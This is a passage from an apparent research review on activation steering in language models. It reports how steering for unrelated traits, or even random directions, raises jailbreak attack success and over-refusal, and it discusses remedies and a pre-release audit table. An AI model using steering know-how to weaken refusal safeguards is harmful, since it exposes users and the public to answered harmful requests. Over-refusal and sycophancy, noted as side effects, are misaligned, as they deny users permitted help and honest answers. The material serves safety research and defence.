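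Between a third and a half of the behaviour pairs were coupled, meaning that steering one behaviour reliably changed the other. Steering a behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others on average. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. This is the difference between the lowest and highest steering strengths, so the change from no steering would be roughly half as large. The strongest side effects in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point.

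The main pattern in these effects was a contrast between elaborate and terse replies, which accounted for about 64% of the variation. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. Reply length explained at most 19% of the variation, so the judge wasn't simply giving longer replies higher scores. Someone who steers towards politeness should check whether the replies also contain more explanation or unrequested advice. This check will miss some side effects, because about half of them stayed largely the same when the researchers removed the elaboration pattern.

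Two behaviours can also have opposite effects on each other, as happened in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each affected the other. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure made it less thorough. Cosine similarity can't predict both effects, because it is the same whichever direction is used for steering. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best variant explained 23%.

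The measurements are fairly repeatable. Results from two separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a second judge from another model family largely agreed with the first. Agreement between the judge and people is less certain. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 important behaviours, and the ratings matched the judge's ranking well for only four, including empathy. The list doesn't include politeness. The closest behaviours are empathy and calming an upset user.

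### Forecasting side effects before steering

Measuring 67 behaviours for every new direction is expensive. Ong and colleagues therefore developed a forecast that uses only one to two thousand ordinary, unsteered replies:

1. Record each reply's activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five further on.
2. Fit a linear map, W, that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
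3. For each behaviour, train a probe, r, that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
4. Carry the steering direction forward with W and read it with the probe.

In symbols,

forecast = (Wv) · r

A positive forecast means steering should increase the behaviour, and a negative one means steering should reduce it. Suppose the map turns (h₁, h₂, h₃) into (h₁ + h₃, 2h₂). The politeness direction v = (3, −1, 0) becomes (3, −2). If the empathy probe is (1, 0.5), the forecast is 3 − 1 = 2, so empathy should rise. If the directness probe is (−0.5, 1), the forecast is −1.5 − 2 = −3.5, so directness should fall. The forecast for how a directness direction affects politeness could have the opposite sign, because it uses a different direction and probe.

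The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. They checked the signs of the 10% of forecasts with the largest predicted effects. The signs were correct for 68%, 78% and 71% in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity did almost as well on this test, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences could be due to chance.

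The forecast was better at ranking all the side effects of a new direction, with average rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also works for behaviours that have no working direction of their own. But the flagged tenth included only about a fifth of the largest side effects, and a behaviour's average sensitivity to other directions predicted the size of the change better. A team can use the forecast to help decide what to test first, but not to establish that a direction is safe.

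### Steering that changes safety by accident

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers computed CAA directions for nine traits unrelated to refusal, such as sycophancy, openness and a preference for short-term rewards. They measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, both alone and combined with simple prompt-level attacks.

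Steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points on the plain requests. With the attacks, the change often exceeded 30 points, with extremes of a 57-point rise and a 50-point fall. The effect was hard to predict from a trait's meaning. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised attack success, as one might expect since it makes a model more agreeable, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems lowered it.

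Some of these directions also changed how often models refused harmless requests (over-refusal). In the Qwen models, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased these refusals, while steering towards self-awareness reduced them.

Most of these side effects would not have shown up on a knowledge test. In four of the six models, MMLU accuracy stayed within about three points of the unsteered score for the three traits checked. But it changed by up to 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B and 12.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B, so the paper's conclusion that steering preserves general abilities is too broad.

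Steering for a harmless purpose can cause the same problem. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models to write JSON, a format that other programs can read. In Llama 2 7B, the share of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%, but the attack success rate on plain harmful requests also rose, from 0% to 11.5%. Steering the models to be more compliant on harmless requests did even more damage. In both cases, steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few words, where a model usually starts either to refuse or to answer.

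*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering with even random directions, or with directions for harmless sparse-autoencoder features, can weaken a model's safeguards. A random direction is still a useful control for the intended behaviour, but it may itself make the model less safe.

### Beyond refusal

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested side effects on a wider range of safety behaviours, using 17 datasets. *SteeringSafety*, the version for the 2026 ICML conference, has 18. The researchers call unintended changes entanglement and measure them as

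entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all datasets outside the target)

If three scores change by 0, 0 and −9 points, the entanglement is √(81 / 3) = 5.2, although the average loss is 3. Squaring gives large changes more weight and stops gains from cancelling losses. It also means an accidental improvement counts as a side effect.

One study tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, targeting harmfulness, hallucination and bias. Reasoning scores hardly changed, with entanglement (a measure of side effects) below 2% in every case. Moral and political judgements changed much more, as did social behaviours such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation. Steered models are usually tested on reasoning and knowledge, which may be the abilities least likely to change, so these tests could miss larger side effects elsewhere.

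The same steering could also have opposite side effects in different models. Steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B's more right-leaning. Conditional steering often reduced the side effects without losing the intended effect, but it worked poorly for bias. Siu and colleagues think this is because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the condition.

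### The dispute over cosine similarity

If a direction's similarity to the refusal direction predicted its effect on safety, developers could screen new directions without generating any text. There is conflicting evidence on whether it does.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* summarises each vector's effect on safety as

slope = (attack success at strength 1.5 − attack success at strength −1.5) / 3

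Vectors that pointed more towards refusal lowered attack success, and those that pointed away raised it. With one type of attack, cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in slope in five of the six models, but only 2% in Qwen2.5-3B. It explained 64% to 98% with the other type of attack and 61% to 92% with no attack.

If the check worked, directions more similar to refusal would raise the refusal score more, giving a positive correlation. Ong and colleagues instead found correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. The 95% confidence intervals reached no higher than 0.19, so there could be a weak positive relationship, but not one strong enough to be useful.

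| | *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors per model | 9 | 46 to 51 |
| Contrast examples | Questions with different answer letters | Prompts that express or suppress a behaviour |
| Steered layer | 44% to 75% of the way through | 46% to 47% of the way through |
| Test prompts | 100 harmful requests, with and without attacks | 96 varied prompts, 16 of them borderline harmful |
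| Measure | Share of harmful requests answered | Judge's score for strict refusal |

The difference in test prompts could explain much of the conflict. A model has no reason to refuse a request to fix a function, so a direction that weakens refusal would change nothing on most of the 96 prompts. Averaging over all 96 could hide a real effect on the other 16. The attacks can't be the main reason, because the first study also found a strong relationship on plain harmful requests.

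The two refusal directions may also represent different things. The first study contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, while Ong and colleagues contrasted prompts that express a behaviour with prompts that suppress it, apparently for refusal too. The work on refusal found that one contrast can capture the recognition of harm and another the act of declining. The studies also steered at different layers, especially in the Qwen models, where the first study used a much later layer.

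Nine vectors is a very small sample, and they fell roughly into two groups, one pointing towards refusal and the other away from it. Two well-separated groups can produce a high correlation even if similarity barely predicts the order within each group. A set of about 50 directions is a harder test and closer to what a developer would face.

*The Rogue Scalpel* reports that random directions can weaken safeguards. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so a vector with near-zero similarity to the refusal direction may still weaken safeguards. A strongly negative similarity is still a good reason to test the vector more thoroughly. Researchers could settle the rest of the dispute by running the 50 or so directions on harmful requests and comparing them with both kinds of refusal direction.

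### Subtracting the refusal-aligned part

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the harm, removing the overlap should reduce it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested this by correcting each steering vector before adding it:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose r = (−0.6, 0, 0.8) in the small model. For the politeness direction v = (3, −1, 0), the dot product v · r is −1.8, so adding v pushes the model away from refusal. The corrected vector is

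v′ = (3, −1, 0) + 1.8 × (−0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.92, −1, 1.44)

The dot product of v′ with r is 0, so adding v′ no longer pushes directly for or against refusal. But the correction also weakens the steering. Adding v moves an activation by 1 on the politeness scale, while adding v′ moves it by only 0.68. Restoring the full effect would take a strength of about 1.5.

Across all traits, strengths and attacks, the correction reduced the average change in attack success by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B, 25% in Llama 2 7B, and 15% to 20% in the other four models. For example, with one type of attack, the average change in Qwen2.5-14B fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

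This improvement is small, given that the component's size seemed to explain most of the variation between vectors. If steering affected safety only through that component, removing it should have eliminated nearly all of the change. The researchers suggest that refusal involves several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and that later layers may rebuild the removed component. Alternatively, similarity to r may correlate with some other property of the vectors that does more of the damage.

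Part of the reduction could also come from steering with a shorter vector. The paper doesn't report whether the corrected vectors steered their own traits as well as the originals did. A better test would adjust the steering strength until both vectors had the same effect on the trait, then compare attack success.

Xiong and colleagues instead added harmful prompts to the harmless ones in their contrast examples. In a preliminary test, the resulting vector damaged safety less than their original compliance vector and was still useful on harmless requests.

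### Replacing part of the model

*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the vector. Its method, Supervised Transcoder Replacement, replaces the part of the steering layer that processes each token separately with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few of many internal numbers are active at once. Behaviours that share numbers in the original layer may then have more separate representations.

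The researchers train only the transcoder, with three goals. Steering should strengthen the target behaviour. On harmful requests, the steered model's predictions should stay close to the original, unsteered model's. With steering off, the model's predictions on ordinary text should also stay close to the original's. They then freeze the transcoder and compute a new steering direction inside it, using CAA or another method.

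They tested the method on corrigibility, measured by the probability of the matching answer to two-option questions. They measured safety on 1,073 harmful requests from three datasets not used in training. Each cell shows the result without steering, with ordinary CAA, and with CAA on the modified model.

| Model | Attack success rate (%) | Corrigibility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4 / 45.9 / 14.5 | 77.1 / 80.3 / 79.5 |
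| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2 / 25.8 / 14.4 | 76.7 / 83.2 / 82.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9 / 32.8 / 12.3 | 73.2 / 81.5 / 84.1 |

In Gemma-3-4B, ordinary CAA raised corrigibility by about three points but attack success by 34 points. The replacement prevented most of the rise in attack success and kept most of the corrigibility gain. It also reduced attack success in all three models for vectors trained only on the target behaviour. It helped less with OPIUM, which already includes a safety goal. In Llama, it reduced attack success for OPIUM by less than one further point, which could be due to chance.

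Some of the improvement in corrigibility came from the replacement itself, which raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 73.2% to 78.2% with steering off. Yu and colleagues also used the same steering strength throughout, so ordinary CAA at a lower strength might have given a better trade-off than the table shows.

The method requires a transcoder trained for each model and examples of the behaviour to protect. The tests used new harmful requests, but refusing such requests was the only behaviour protected. Protecting factual content while steering towards politeness would probably need its own training examples, such as replies that state bad news plainly. Switching steering off leaves the transcoder in place, so a developer who wants the original model back has to restore the part that the transcoder replaced.

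### Choosing the least disruptive change

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect the rest of the activation without listing which behaviours matter. Their method, COAST, estimates the damage from changing an activation h to x as

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations on general text. It gives a change a higher estimated damage in directions where ordinary activations are large, on the assumption that the model uses those directions more. Like rotation, COAST keeps the activation's length fixed and moves the activation to a chosen cosine similarity with the steering direction. Many activations meet both conditions, and COAST searches for the one with the least estimated damage.

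Suppose an activation is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the steering direction is (1, 0, 0), and the chosen similarity is 0.6. Ordinary rotation gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which shrinks the second and third numbers by the same proportion. If a squared change in the second number is counted as four times as damaging as one in the third, COAST gives about (0.6, 0.55, 0.58). This preserves more of the second number and less of the third, reducing the estimated damage to the two together from 0.083 to 0.058.

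At the same steering effect, accuracy on six small benchmarks was up to 20 points higher with COAST than with addition. Ordinary rotation did almost as well as COAST, differing by at most about 0.3 points in accuracy and 2 points in steering effect across four models, averaged over steering strengths. Most of COAST's advantage over addition therefore seems to come from rotating the activation, not from the weights in Σ.

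The estimated damage tracked lost accuracy closely in Qwen2.5-14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. But these correlations came from varying the steering strength, and stronger steering would tend to increase any measure of disturbance while lowering accuracy. They therefore don't show that Σ is the best way to weigh the changes.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering models away from refusal and measured side effects mainly as lost accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether COAST would keep refusal intact while someone steers towards politeness. Of the three remedies, only the transcoder replacement brought attack success back near its unsteered level, and it did so for one target behaviour.

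### An audit for each behaviour

Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. The tests should compare it, on the same inputs, with the unsteered model and with one instructed in its prompt to behave the desired way, since Yang and colleagues found that no steering method beat prompting on the trade-off between the intended effect and side effects.

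If an unsteered model answers 4 out of 100 harmful requests and the steered model answers 8, the difference could easily be due to chance. A team needs several hundred requests to detect a change of that size.

The audit for every behaviour should include simple prompt-level attacks as well as plain harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) found that steering could reduce over-refusal without harming general abilities or the refusal of ordinary harmful requests, but that it still made the models substantially easier to attack.

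| Steering target | What to test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | Harmful requests, with and without attacks | The model answers more of them |
| Less toxicity | Hostile statements about groups that the model can accept or reject | It agrees more often, even if its own wording is clean |
| Less toxicity | Summaries of texts about abuse | They omit the targeted group or what happened |
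| Less toxicity | Moral and political questions | The answers shift or become vague |
| More or less refusal | Harmless requests with alarming words | The model refuses more of them |
| More or less refusal | Harmful requests, with and without attacks | Attack success rises, even if only under attack |
| More or less refusal | Users' mistaken claims and requests for advice | The model flatters users or tries to prolong the conversation |
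| More or less refusal | Knowledge and mathematics questions | Accuracy falls, even without any refusals |
| More politeness | Questions where the honest answer is bad news | The reply hides, softens or omits the bad news |
| More politeness | Users' mistaken claims | The model agrees instead of correcting them |
| More politeness | Short factual questions | Replies add examples or advice that nobody asked for |
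| More politeness | Harmful and harmless requests, with and without attacks | The refusal rate changes on either kind |
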